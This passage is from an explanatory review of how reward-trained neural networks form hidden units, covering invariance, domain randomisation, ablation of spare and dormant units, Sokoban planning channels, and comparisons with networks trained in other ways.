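| Wall, dark | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |

Multiplying each image by its error and adding the results gives −0.67 for every pixel. The first round of updates therefore only subtracts a uniform brightness pattern from the weights. After many rounds, the weights settle at (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which is half of (1, −1, −1, 1), and the constant goes to zero.

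In the version without a constant, the weights had reached the same pattern even though the light never changed, because the unit had no other way to predict 0 for a blank wall. A unit's invariance can therefore come from how the network is built, without any variation in training.

A background that is correlated with reward has the opposite effect. Suppose one pixel shows the object and another shows a sign behind it that is twice as bright, and both are visible exactly when the reward comes. Every rewarded image is (1, 2), so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1 to 2. They stop changing at (0.2, 0.4), where the prediction is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the error is zero. The sign then contributes 80% of the prediction. Only images in which the sign appears without the reward, or the reward comes without the sign, can change this, so even the variety that the diversity hypothesis calls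 for may leave the sign's weight unchanged.

### Units, layers and behaviour

An agent can behave the same in any light even if none of its hidden units is invariant to lighting. Suppose one unit has weights (1, 0, 0, 1), another has (0, 1, 1, 0), and the output is the first activation minus the second. Adding light c to every pixel changes the activations for the object from 2 and 0 to 2 + 2c and 2c, but the output stays at 2. Since the prediction is correct in any light, training never pushes either unit towards invariance. A probe could still read the brightness from the second unit.

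In a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, including the outputs. An agent trained by Q-learning would still choose the same action, because doubling the outputs doesn't change which one is highest. Its behaviour would therefore be unaffected by a change in lighting that alters every active hidden unit.

Conversely, an agent can fail in the dark even if one of its layers contains a unit that detects an object equally well in any light, because later layers also depend on other units. Invariance in behaviour and invariance in a few units are therefore only weak evidence for each other. At the level of a whole layer, the overall pattern of activations can be nearly the same under two kinds of lighting even if some units respond very differently.

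### Object colour behind coloured filters

People see a tomato as red both at noon and under a yellow lamp, although different light reaches the eye. This is called colour constancy. Shibata and Kurizaki (2012), in *Emergence of color constancy illusion through reinforcement learning with a neural network*, tested whether reward could produce it. Their network received raw image signals and had to move a randomly coloured object to a location that depended on the object's colour. A translucent filter covered half of the field, and its colour and angle changed randomly between episodes.

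The task met the requirements of the four-pixel example. The filter varied independently of the correct destination, and a network that confused the filter's colour with the object's would take the object to the wrong place. After training, the hidden neurons represented the object's colour mostly independently of the filter. A report from the following year, *Emergence of "Color Constancy" through Learning of Behaviors by Reinforcement Learning* (Shibata and Kurizaki, 2013), claimed this only for "some hidden neurons". The narrower claim is more plausible, because correcting for the filter may require other units that respond to it.

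They also tested the network as a whole by adding new output neurons and training them, using the correct answers, to report the object's red, green and blue values. This training included only images without a filter. When they then covered the test images with coloured filters, the outputs were very close to the object's actual colour. The extra training could not have taught the outputs to discount a filter, so this ability probably came from what the network had learned through reward.

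The evidence would be stronger with an untrained network as a control. The abstracts of the two papers include neither this comparison nor figures for individual units. If the filters were only lightly tinted, even an untrained network's activations might not have changed much, and the new outputs would have been nearly correct anyway.

It is also unclear how the network discounted the filter. It may have used a colour version of the weights (1, −1, −1, 1). A blue filter makes both the object and the floor beside it bluer, so subtracting the floor's blueness from the object's removes much of the change. A single unit with fixed weights could do this only for an object in one place, but the object moved and the filter's edge could fall at any angle, so the network probably needed several units that covered different parts of the field.

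Shibata and Kurizaki treated colour constancy as an optical illusion, because what people perceive differs from the light that arrives. They suggested that such illusions come from learning to behave appropriately. If so, invariance is a by-product of the task, and training on a task where the filter's colour determined the goal should have produced units that respond to the filter instead. They don't report this experiment, which would have been a good test of whether reward was responsible.

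### Robot arms trained in random colours

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) compared networks trained with and without visual variation. Two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, had to reach a red ball placed at random, on a table for Fetch and in a block of space beside the robot for Jaco. The only reward was +1 for reaching the ball. The network had two convolutional layers, a dense layer and a recurrent layer, all trained with PPO. Some agents received only a 64 by 64 pixel camera image, and others also received readings from the arm's joints. The researchers trained five networks with different seeds for each combination.

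Domain randomisation gave the robot, table, floor and sky new colours, textures and colour gradients at every step, while the ball stayed the same red. The lighting, reflections and camera position never varied in training, so the researchers could vary them to test whether the agents coped with new kinds of change. The results table shows the percentage of targets the agents reached in five of the tests.

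| Robot | Colours in training | Joint readings | Standard scene | Red cube added | Dim light | Reflective surface | Camera moved 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Fixed | No | 100 | 78 | 47 | 45 | 1 |
| Fetch | Fixed | Yes | 100 | 24 | 33 | 57 | 0 |
| Fetch | Random | No | 98 | 91 | 89 | 97 | 9 |
| Fetch | Random | Yes | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 15 |
| Jaco | Fixed | No | 100 | 27 | 87 | 73 | 39 |
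| Jaco | Fixed | Yes | 100 | 26 | 59 | 62 | 40 |
| Jaco | Random | No | 65 | 64 | 47 | 43 | 14 |
| Jaco | Random | Yes | 99 | 97 | 44 | 95 | 36 |

The agents trained with fixed colours seem to have learned to find something red. A red cube badly disrupted three of the four kinds of agent. A yellow ball, which also contains red in a camera image, disrupted the Jaco agents among them more than a blue ball did. During training, the ball's red colour had been enough to distinguish it from everything else in the scene, so the agents could earn the reward by looking for red alone.

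Training with random colours made the agents much less sensitive to the cube, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In another test, Dai and colleagues tested the best network of each kind with the cube in nine different positions. The Jaco agent with random colours and joint readings averaged only 46% success, compared with 97% in the table, and both Fetch agents with random colours averaged about 50%. The researchers emphasise that success varied little between positions but don't explain why the averages were so much lower. Agents trained with random colours still did better in this test than those trained with fixed colours.

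In dim light, training with random colours helped the Fetch agents greatly, but the Jaco agents did worse with it than without it. Dimming the scene also darkens the ball, the only thing whose appearance never varied in training. An agent can learn to ignore the floor's colour but still depend on the ball's exact brightness, and dimming would then cause failures that random floor colours could not prevent.

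Jaco agents trained with random colours and no joint readings succeeded almost every time in randomly coloured scenes, but in only 65% of attempts in the standard scene, which uses the simulator's plain colours. The gap was the same when the researchers kept the colours constant within each episode, so colour changes during an episode did not cause it. Dai and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the random visuals. A unit that has become invariant over one range of images may still respond differently outside that range, and the plain scene seems to have been outside it.

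The researchers also synthesised preferred images for channels in the best network of each kind. In Fetch agents trained with fixed colours, many second-layer channels preferred plain red. In agents trained with random colours, the preferred images in this layer resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green, the complement of red. The blue-green surround means that red around the ball lowers the activation, as it would in a colour version of (1, −1, −1, 1), so such a channel would respond less to a large red wall than to a ball. But the Jaco agents had channels with colour gradients even when they trained with fixed colours, so these channels can arise without randomisation.

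Preferred images can also be misleading in these networks. One first-layer channel in a Jaco agent looked dead because its preferred image was almost black, but switching it off lowered success from 81% to 72%. Across all 40 networks, filters trained with random colours had more spatial structure than those trained with fixed colours, but the difference was clear only in the first layer and very small in the second. Spatial structure is different from invariance, which the study did not measure for any single unit.

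It did measure the invariance of whole layers. The researchers recorded a layer's activations in each of the test scenes, reduced every pattern to a point on a plane, and calculated how thoroughly the points from different scenes were mixed. To score a point, they gave nearer neighbours more weight, divided the total weight of all its neighbours by the weight of those from the same scene, and took the natural logarithm. The score is 0 if all of a point's near neighbours come from its own scene, and ln 2, or 0.69, if half of them do.

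| Robot | Joint readings | First layer, fixed colours | First layer, random colours | Recurrent layer, fixed colours | Recurrent layer, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Fetch | Yes | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Jaco | No | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Jaco | Yes | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.37 |

The scores were higher in the recurrent layer than in the first layer, and higher with random colours than with fixed ones. This is good evidence that variation in training makes layers more invariant. However, an arm that fails in dim light also ends up in different positions from one that succeeds, so part of the separation between scenes may come from what the agent did rather than how the scene looked.

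High invariance in a layer did not guarantee good behaviour. The highest invariance score, 1.37, came from the Jaco agent that reached only 44% of its targets in dim light. The score is an average over all the test scenes, and this agent's activations for dim light and visual noise were the least mixed with those for the standard scene.

Some of the agents' robustness probably came from memory rather than invariant filters. When the researchers held the recurrent layer's state at its average value, the performance of the Jaco agent with joint readings fell from 99% to 75% if it was trained with random colours, but only from 99.5% to 94% if it was trained with fixed colours. When the surroundings change at every step but the ball doesn't, combining several images helps the agent distinguish the ball from its surroundings, even if the response to each image varies.

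Making the robot invisible cut success to about zero for seven of the eight kinds of agent, but the Jaco agent with joint readings and random colours still reached 92% of the targets. This agent had little need to see the arm because its joint readings already gave the arm's position, and random colours had made the arm's image a less dependable source of the same information.

### What happens to features that the reward does not need

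If training by reward favours only the features that predict reward, a network might lose information about everything else. Granato, Cartoni and colleagues tested this in *Integrating unsupervised and reinforcement learning in human categorical perception* (2022), using a model that sorted 64 pictures of simple shapes, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four sizes. In each run, the model had to sort the pictures by colour, shape or size, giving one of four responses. Its reward depended on how close its response was to the correct one.

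The model had two layers of on-off hidden units that could also run in reverse, to reconstruct the picture from the activations. The first layer learned to do this before the task began, without any reward. The second layer learned during the task from a mixture of two signals:

Δw = λ × (change that improves reconstruction) + (1 − λ) × α(r − r̄)(y − p)x

In the second part, r is the reward, r̄ is the predicted reward, α is a step size and x is the input that the weight carried. The unit's output y is 1 or 0, and p is its probability of being 1. If the reward is better than predicted, the update makes the unit more likely to repeat what it just did. The reward signal reaches the hidden units directly, without backpropagation from the response. Changing λ from 1 to 0 in five steps let the researchers move this layer from learning with no reward to learning only from reward.

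As the reward's share grew, the reconstructions became less accurate, with a correlation of 0.68. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a smaller λ also means less training in reconstruction. The content of the reconstructions is better evidence that reward selected the features. When the model sorted by colour, they were coloured blobs with no clear shape. When it sorted by shape, they were standard shapes without their original colour or size, and when it sorted by size, they were colourless blobs of different sizes. The pictures were the same in all three cases, so the sorting rule must have determined what the layer kept. Without reward, the model grouped the pictures by colour regardless of the rule.

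Discarding information helped only up to a point. With 10 units in the second layer, the average final reward was 0.81 when the layer learned without the reward signal, 0.92 when that signal had a large share in its learning, and 0.90 when it was the only signal. In one size-sorting example, the model that used only the reward signal in this layer almost merged two of the four sizes, and one of its four groups contained only small bars. With 50 units, the differences were smaller and the best mixture used less of the reward signal. Granato and colleagues suggest that learning from reward alone is slow and unstable at first because the units behave randomly while the reward predictions are still poor.

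None of these models was trained only by reward, since even at λ = 0 the first layer had learned without it. A poor reconstruction also doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the layer might still carry the object's shape in a form that its reverse connections can't turn back into a picture. A probe would be a better test.

*A Spiking Neural Network Model of Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nakano, Otsuka and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment with a useful control. The agent had to reach the middle of a seven-position corridor by moving left or right. It saw its position only as a handwritten digit, in different handwriting each time. The hidden units were spiking neurons, which send brief pulses. Reward trained their connections to the image with updates like those in the four-pixel example, but also scaled by how active the unit was.

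After training, the researchers showed the network new images of the digits and plotted the hidden activity in two dimensions. Digits that called for the same move produced similar activity, although a 0, a 1 and a 2 look quite different. In the control, the agent received the same reward for every action in every position. The digits then clustered by appearance, with the 1 set apart because it looks least like the others. This control, which is similar to shuffling the rewards, shows that the grouping by action came from reward and not just from exposure to the images.

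This invariance goes further than ignoring a lamp or a filter, because the network ignored the digit's identity when it didn't affect the best move. The evidence concerns the hidden layer as a whole, and Nakano and colleagues judged the groups from a plot. The action neurons also sent signals back to the hidden neurons, so some of the similarity may reflect the chosen action rather than how the hidden neurons processed the image.

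### Backgrounds that go with reward

The same process that removes irrelevant features preserves any background that predicts reward. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they correlate with progress.

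The researchers also changed the images, which gives stronger evidence than saliency maps alone. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still be trained to the target score of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average score on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard had therefore made agents worse at new levels, although it made training easier. Covering it improved scores by only around 10%, so most of the difficulty with new levels must have had other causes.

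*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an agent may overfit to the part of the environment's dynamics it has explored, which would make it fail in new levels even if its vision were perfect. To isolate the visual problem, Song and colleagues kept the task the same in every level and changed only the images. Each observation had two parts that both encoded the state of the task. One part encoded it the same way in every level, while the other encoded it differently in each level, like a background that moves with the character but is drawn differently every time.

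They analysed this mathematically for a standard control problem with a linear controller, which multiplies each part of the observation by weights to calculate the action. Within a single level, the controller can take a share α of the action from the part of the observation that is constant across levels, and the remaining 1 − α from the background. Every value of α earns the same reward in that level, but only α = 1 works in other levels. In a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove the background's contribution.

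The background's contribution persists for the same reason as the bright sign's in the two-pixel example. In the researchers' simulations, the loss of performance in new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of background inputs. The default setting had 1,000 background inputs and 100 useful ones. The background may also take up most of the pixels in a camera image.

The design of the network also matters. Adding layers to the linear controller reduced the loss in new levels, even though the extra layers did not let it compute anything new. In another test, the researchers showed convolutional networks only the background, so the networks could succeed only by memorising each level. NatureCNN, a later version of the Atari network, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even 2. The larger IMPALA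 also did best of the three in new levels, both in a synthetic task and in CoinRun, so a network with more weights doesn't necessarily rely more on the background.

These tests measured behaviour, and nobody identified the hidden units that responded to the scoreboard or the clouds. Blüml and colleagues' 2025 results on altered Atari games have the same limitation.

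## How do hidden units divide the work?

A game-playing agent may have to dodge enemies and collect coins, and its hidden units can divide these jobs in several ways. Each job may be handled by a single unit. Several units may do the same job, so that if one fails, the others can still do it. Or every unit may contribute a little to both jobs. Agents with any of these arrangements can play equally well, so performance doesn't reveal which one an agent uses. Finding a unit that responds to enemies doesn't reveal it either, because that unit may be the only one that does or one of ten.

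### Removing units singly and in pairs

Researchers can use ablation to distinguish the arrangements if they remove units in more than one combination. For example, three networks might each have four hidden units, A, B, C and D. In the "one unit per job" network, A controls dodging enemies, C controls collecting coins, and B and D do nothing. In the "spares" network, either A or B is enough to dodge enemies, and either C or D is enough to collect coins. In the "spread" network, every unit contributes a quarter of each job. The table gives the percentage of enemies dodged, then the percentage of coins collected.

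| Units removed | One unit per job | Spares | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| A | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| A and B | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| A and C | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 |

Units are spares for each other if removing both does more damage than the two single removals added together. In the "spares" network, removing A or B alone does no damage, but removing both eliminates all the dodging. In the other two networks, the damage from removing both equals the sum of the damage from removing each. Both kinds of test are needed, because a researcher who removed only single units from the "spares" network would conclude that none of them mattered, and one who removed only A and B together could not distinguish "spares" from "one unit per job".

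In real networks, redundant units usually add their outputs together, so removing one weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a Q-learning agent values jumping over an enemy at 0.9 and running on at 0.5, and units A and B each contribute 0.3 to the value of jumping. Without A, jumping is still worth 0.6, so the agent jumps. Without both, jumping is worth 0.3, so the agent runs into the enemy. Removing a unit can therefore change the network's outputs without changing the agent's behaviour.

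Testing every pair of units soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs. Pair tests also miss cases where three units can each do the same job alone, because removing any two leaves the third to do it. Researchers therefore tend to remove larger groups, which is quicker but doesn't show how the units within a group share the work.

### Blocks of units in a balancing agent

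In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) removed blocks of units from the policy network of an actor-critic agent. The network had dense layers of 400 and 300 units. It received measurements of a cart and pole instead of images, so the results concern the control of movement, not vision. They trained the agent separately on three tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a cart and balancing it, balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. They then set 5% to 90% of a layer's units to zero, shifting the block along the layer ten units at a time.

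In the first layer, the reward in both swing-up tasks fell gradually as larger blocks of units were removed, but the agent that only had to balance a pole could generally lose half the layer without harm. In the second layer, removing even small blocks sharply reduced the reward in the two tasks with a cart, while removing a third of the layer had little effect on the pendulum agent. Meyes and colleagues inferred that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart.

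This comparison is between networks trained on different tasks, so it is weak evidence that any one network does the two jobs in separate layers. Balancing a pole that is already upright may simply be easier and leave half of the first layer unused.

Removing units from the network trained on the full cart-and-pole task is more informative. The agent failed when either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 of the first layer were removed, but removing most other blocks of 20 units made little difference. In two other cases, the agent's reward fell to about half, but it could still swing the pole up. One agent held the pole upright briefly, dropped it and tried again, while the other dropped it and left it spinning until the end of the episode. The missing units might have been specific to balancing. But balancing needs finer control than swinging up, so damage that made every movement slightly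 less accurate could have had the same effect.

Other results suggest that many units shared the work. Removing some blocks of units made no difference to the reward, and removing others increased it, perhaps because their units had been interfering with the rest. In the undamaged network, the activations of single units were only weakly correlated with the agent's actions. While the agent balanced the pole, the layer as a whole alternated between two distinct patterns, one for each direction of the cart, although most units did not clearly show the direction individually.

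Researchers can't match such blocks by number across training runs. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) had already avoided this problem by training a network from scratch five times, removing ten groups of units one at a time, and comparing groups across runs by how their removal changed the network's outputs.

### Units for value and units for action

In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts reward. Suppose an agent stands in a straight corridor and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit at the right end. The best action is "right" everywhere, so the actor can choose it without information about the agent's position. The critic needs that information because, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value is 1 at one step from the exit, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three.

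*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, because of such differences, no shared representation will generally be optimal for both the actor and the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's error dominates training, the shared layers may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions. If the actor's error dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and make training unstable. Both errors therefore compete for the same units, which may end up serving the actor, the critic or both.

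Researchers can classify a hidden unit by testing whether its activation tracks the value of the agent's situation, or the agent's preference for a particular action, more closely than expected by chance. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, gave agents their position and velocity instead of images. Units for value and units for the policy both became more common during training, and performance fell as the researchers silenced more of either kind. Makino (2022), in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, also used numerical inputs, for agents that learned to move an object and to lick a spout. Units encoding the value of each action became more common with training. Removing them (11.3% of all units for moving and 14.0% for licking) slowed the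 learning of a task that combined the two, but removing the same number of units as a control did not.

An agent that sees images also has to work out where it is, so the shares of units for value and action could be quite different. Even a unit that closely matches value may not be tracking it. In the corridor, value changes with distance to the exit, so only moving the reward would show which of the two the unit follows.

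### A network that sorts its plans by direction

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game from 10 by 10 colour images, with one pixel for each square of the level. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Training included no added penalty to encourage the network to divide the work.

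The network has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each. Each channel is a map of the level, like the maze network's cheese channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by eye and sorted them into groups.

| Group | What a high activation indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The agent will push a box from this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will move from this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
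| Combined paths | A planned movement in one of several directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's very next move | 8 |
| Objects | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No clear pattern | 21 |

Only eight channels mainly represent objects. Most of the others represent what the agent is going to do. The box-movement channels include three for pushes up, six for down, five for left and six for right.

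People who sort channels by eye might mistake a channel that represents where the boxes are now for one that represents where the agent plans to move them. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict every channel's activations from the current positions of the objects alone. The correlation between predicted and actual activations stayed below 0.2 for all channels. When they added the agent's later moves to the predictor's inputs, the correlation rose to 0.66 for the box-movement channels.

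They then tested how much the network depended on 59 "path channels", which comprised the box-movement, agent-movement and combined groups. At each step, they erased what a channel had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute its activations from the current image. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference wasn't due to the number of channels erased, they also erased a random 37 of the 59 path channels, which still reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%.

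These figures also suggest that the path channels are not mainly spares. The 37 chosen at random make up 63% of the path channels, and disabling them did 72% as much damage as disabling all 59. If most were spares, the remaining 22 should have made up for much of that loss.

This test erased only memory, so it is little evidence of how important the next-action channels are, since the network can recompute them at every step. When the researchers instead edited these channels to favour another move, the agent changed its action at least 98.9% of the time. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, partly because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

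Some channels for the same direction differ in how far ahead they represent movements. Short-term channels represent movements up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels represent those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the first one, and then a short-term channel takes over. Copies of a channel in several layers also make planning faster. A 3 by 3 filter can pass information only one square at a time, so each additional layer extends the plan by another square.

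Short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another at the same square, which forces a choice between routes. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The suppression was absent at the start of training but had its final pattern after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, although the weights involved continued to grow.

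Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar division in four more networks trained with different seeds. They used an automatic test to find channels that accurately predicted future movements. It found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. The test only partly agreed with the labels they had assigned by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain. All five networks share a design that may favour this division, since every channel is a map that can mark a route square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that networks with other designs, or trained on other games, may learn something different.

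### Modules encouraged by a penalty

The Sokoban channels have different jobs, but they constantly exchange signals. A module is a more separate arrangement, a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged modules by adding a penalty to the actor's training:

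penalty = λ Σ log(1 + (d − dₛ)|w|)

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is the distance between the two units it joins, dₛ is a constant that adjusts how much distance counts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers assign each unit a position along a line in its layer, and these positions determine the distances. During training, the method also swaps units' positions when this lowers the penalty, so units that work together tend to end up close together.

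The agents had to either reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding moving obstacles or go to the correct one of two keys. They received the coordinates of objects instead of images. As the penalty on connections became stronger, the networks separated into modules that each controlled movement along one axis, such as left and right. This makes sense in a grid, where the horizontal distance to a goal matters mostly for horizontal moves, so connections between the two axes add more penalty than reward.

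An algorithm found the modules automatically by grouping strongly connected units. It then merged neighbouring groups if the merged group was more isolated or better matched the units whose activations vary together. The researchers tested a module's function by setting all its weights to −50, which effectively disables it. Disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95% in one network and forward and backward moves by 83% in another. The division was less clean in a network trained with a weaker penalty. Disabling one of its modules reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

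Reversing the sign of a module's weights did more harm than disabling the module. In one network, up and down moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. This fell to nine successes per failure with the module disabled, and to one success per 103 failures with its weights reversed. Disabling the module mostly stopped the agent from moving along that axis, while reversing its weights sent the agent the wrong way.

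At the penalty strength where the modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two tasks with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in the task with keys. The penalty also left these networks with about a tenth of their usual number of parameters or fewer, which may explain some of the drop. The tasks split naturally by axis, but the clear separation appeared only as Soligo and colleagues strengthened the penalty, so reward alone was evidently not enough to produce it.

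### Units that do nothing

A network can also appear to have a few specialists because most of its units are idle. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score for each unit i in a layer of H units:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|)

E|hᵢ| is the average size of the unit's activation over many inputs, ignoring its sign. The unit's score is this average divided by the average for the whole layer, and the unit is dormant if its score is at most a chosen threshold, τ (tau). For example, four units with average activations of 2.4, 1.2, 0.38 and 0.02 have a layer average of 1, so their scores are the same four numbers. With τ = 0.1, the last unit is dormant, although it isn't dead. With τ = 0, only dead units count as dormant.

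Sokar and colleagues tracked dead units in DQN, a successor to the 2013 Atari network that also learns from screen images. The share of dead units rose steadily during training. The main cause seems to be that the network's training targets include its own estimates, so the targets keep changing as it learns.

The researchers tested this explanation with an image classifier. The number of dormant units fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they repeatedly shuffled the labels, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. They also trained Atari agents on a fixed collection of recorded play. Dormant units still accumulated, so a changing supply of images was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell.

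Dormant units tended to stay dormant, and removing them all during training did not affect the agent's performance. This also distinguishes them from spares, because an agent can lose any one spare without harm but not all of them at once. Making the layers two or four times wider left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

Idle units can undermine the usual control for an ablation. Suppose that 26 of a layer's 256 units are active and share every job equally. A researcher removes 20 of the active units because they respond to enemies, and the agent fails. As a control, the researcher removes 20 random units, but only about two of them are active, so the agent's performance barely drops. The chosen units look like specialists in enemies, although they do the same work as the other active units. For a fair control, the researcher would pick the random units from the active ones and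 also test other behaviours.

Dormant units also seem to make further learning harder. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to copy a better agent, its performance got worse, while a newly initialised network kept improving. Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. ReDo reduced the number of dormant units and improved scores across 17 Atari games. Performance collapsed when they reset random units or the most active ones instead.

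Later work questions whether the size of a unit's activation is a good measure of its contribution. In a ReLU network, dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the unit's activation-based score falls roughly a hundredfold. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that such scores do not always reflect what units do, and that resetting units according to them can fail to restore an agent's ability to learn. It proposes measuring gradients instead.

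The score can also miss units that carry no information. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a unit's score is zero exactly when its activation has zero gradient for every input and is zero for at least one input. A unit whose activation is always 3 meets only the first condition, so it counts as active even though its activation doesn't depend on the image.

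## Does reward produce different hidden units from other kinds of training?

Most of the hidden units described so far come from studies that did not train a second network on the same images by another method. An edge detector or a wall detector might form under almost any training, because images contain edges and mazes contain walls. To attribute a unit to reward, researchers have to show that labels, reconstruction or some other training signal would not have produced it. Granato and colleagues came close by varying the strength of the reward signal in one layer.

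Training by reward may produce different hidden units from training on labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) notes that a network trained on labels comes to represent images with similar labels alike. A network trained by reward has to separate images that call for different actions or lead to different rewards, regardless of how a person would label them.

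### Eight networks and a virtual rodent

Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison, in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*. They trained eight convolutional networks of the same design, each ending in a layer of 128 units, on 64 by 64 pixel colour images from a camera on the head of a simulated rodent. The rodent had four tasks: climbing out of a bowl-shaped valley, jumping over gaps, finding orbs in a maze, and tapping an orb twice with a set pause in between.

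One network, trained by reward, was the visual part of the agent that controlled the rodent. Four others learned to predict labels, which were the reward that followed each image, the task, the body's orientation, or all three. Three more learned without labels, two by reconstructing the image and one by judging whether two images were consecutive. Lindsay and colleagues had only one copy of the reward-trained network, but they trained three copies of each of the other seven from different random weights. They also examined untrained networks.

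They showed every network 2,048 test images and compared them using representational similarity analysis. In the first of the four layers they recorded, many networks had nearly the same table of distances between images. By the last layer, many of the similarities between networks were close to zero. The reward-trained network was on average the least similar to the others, especially in the first three layers. Its closest match in most layers was the network that had learned to identify the task. The agent received no cue about which task it was in, so it had to identify the task from the image.

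The untrained networks were also fairly similar to the trained ones, particularly in the early layers, so much of what the networks had in common came from their shared design rather than from training.

To measure how selective single units were, Lindsay and colleagues used a sparseness score:

s = (1 − (Σ rᵢ)² / (n Σ rᵢ²)) / (1 − 1/n)

Here rᵢ is the unit's response to image i, and n is the number of images. With four images, a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0, one that responds equally to only two of them scores 0.67, and one that responds to only one scores 1. Units in the reward-trained network scored higher than those in the other networks, especially in the last two layers. The reward-trained network's units also scored highly on photographs of natural scenes, so the result does not depend on images from the agent's own surroundings. But the score doesn't show what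 a unit responds to and, like other measures of selectivity, it can be high for a barely active unit.

The networks differed most in how many independent directions their activity varied along. The table shows how many directions accounted for 85% of the variance in the last layer. For networks with three copies, the number is the average.

| What the network learned to do | Outputs | Directions |
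|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward after the image | 1 | 1.33 |
| Report the body's orientation | 3 | 3.67 |
| Identify the task | 4 | 4.33 |
| All three of these | 8 | 7 |
| Judge whether two images were consecutive | 1 | 5.33 |
| Reconstruct the image (variational autoencoder) | 12,288 | 8 |
| Reconstruct the image (standard autoencoder) | 12,288 | 10.67 |
| Earn reward in the four tasks | 38 | 22 |

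The first and last rows are the most informative pair. Both networks learned from reward, but the first was trained to predict it as a label, while the last had to act to obtain it. The predictor needed little more than one direction in its hidden activity, so information about reward is not enough to produce the varied activity of the network that acted. An agent has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, even when the immediate reward is the same.

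Reward may have preserved much of this variety from the random starting weights rather than created it. The untrained networks also had high-dimensional activity in the last layer, and Lindsay and colleagues infer that the other kinds of training reduced this dimensionality.

The agent's 38 outputs, one for each way of moving the body, don't alone explain the reward-trained network's visual activity. Lindsay and colleagues tested this by training networks to copy the agent's movements. A network that received only images did this poorly. When they added readings from the rodent's body, the network learned to set its visual activations to zero and predicted about 40% of the variance in the movements from the body readings alone. Copying an expert's actions may therefore teach a network's visual units nothing when another input predicts those actions better. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that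 the reward-trained agent used vision to identify goals and plan over longer periods.

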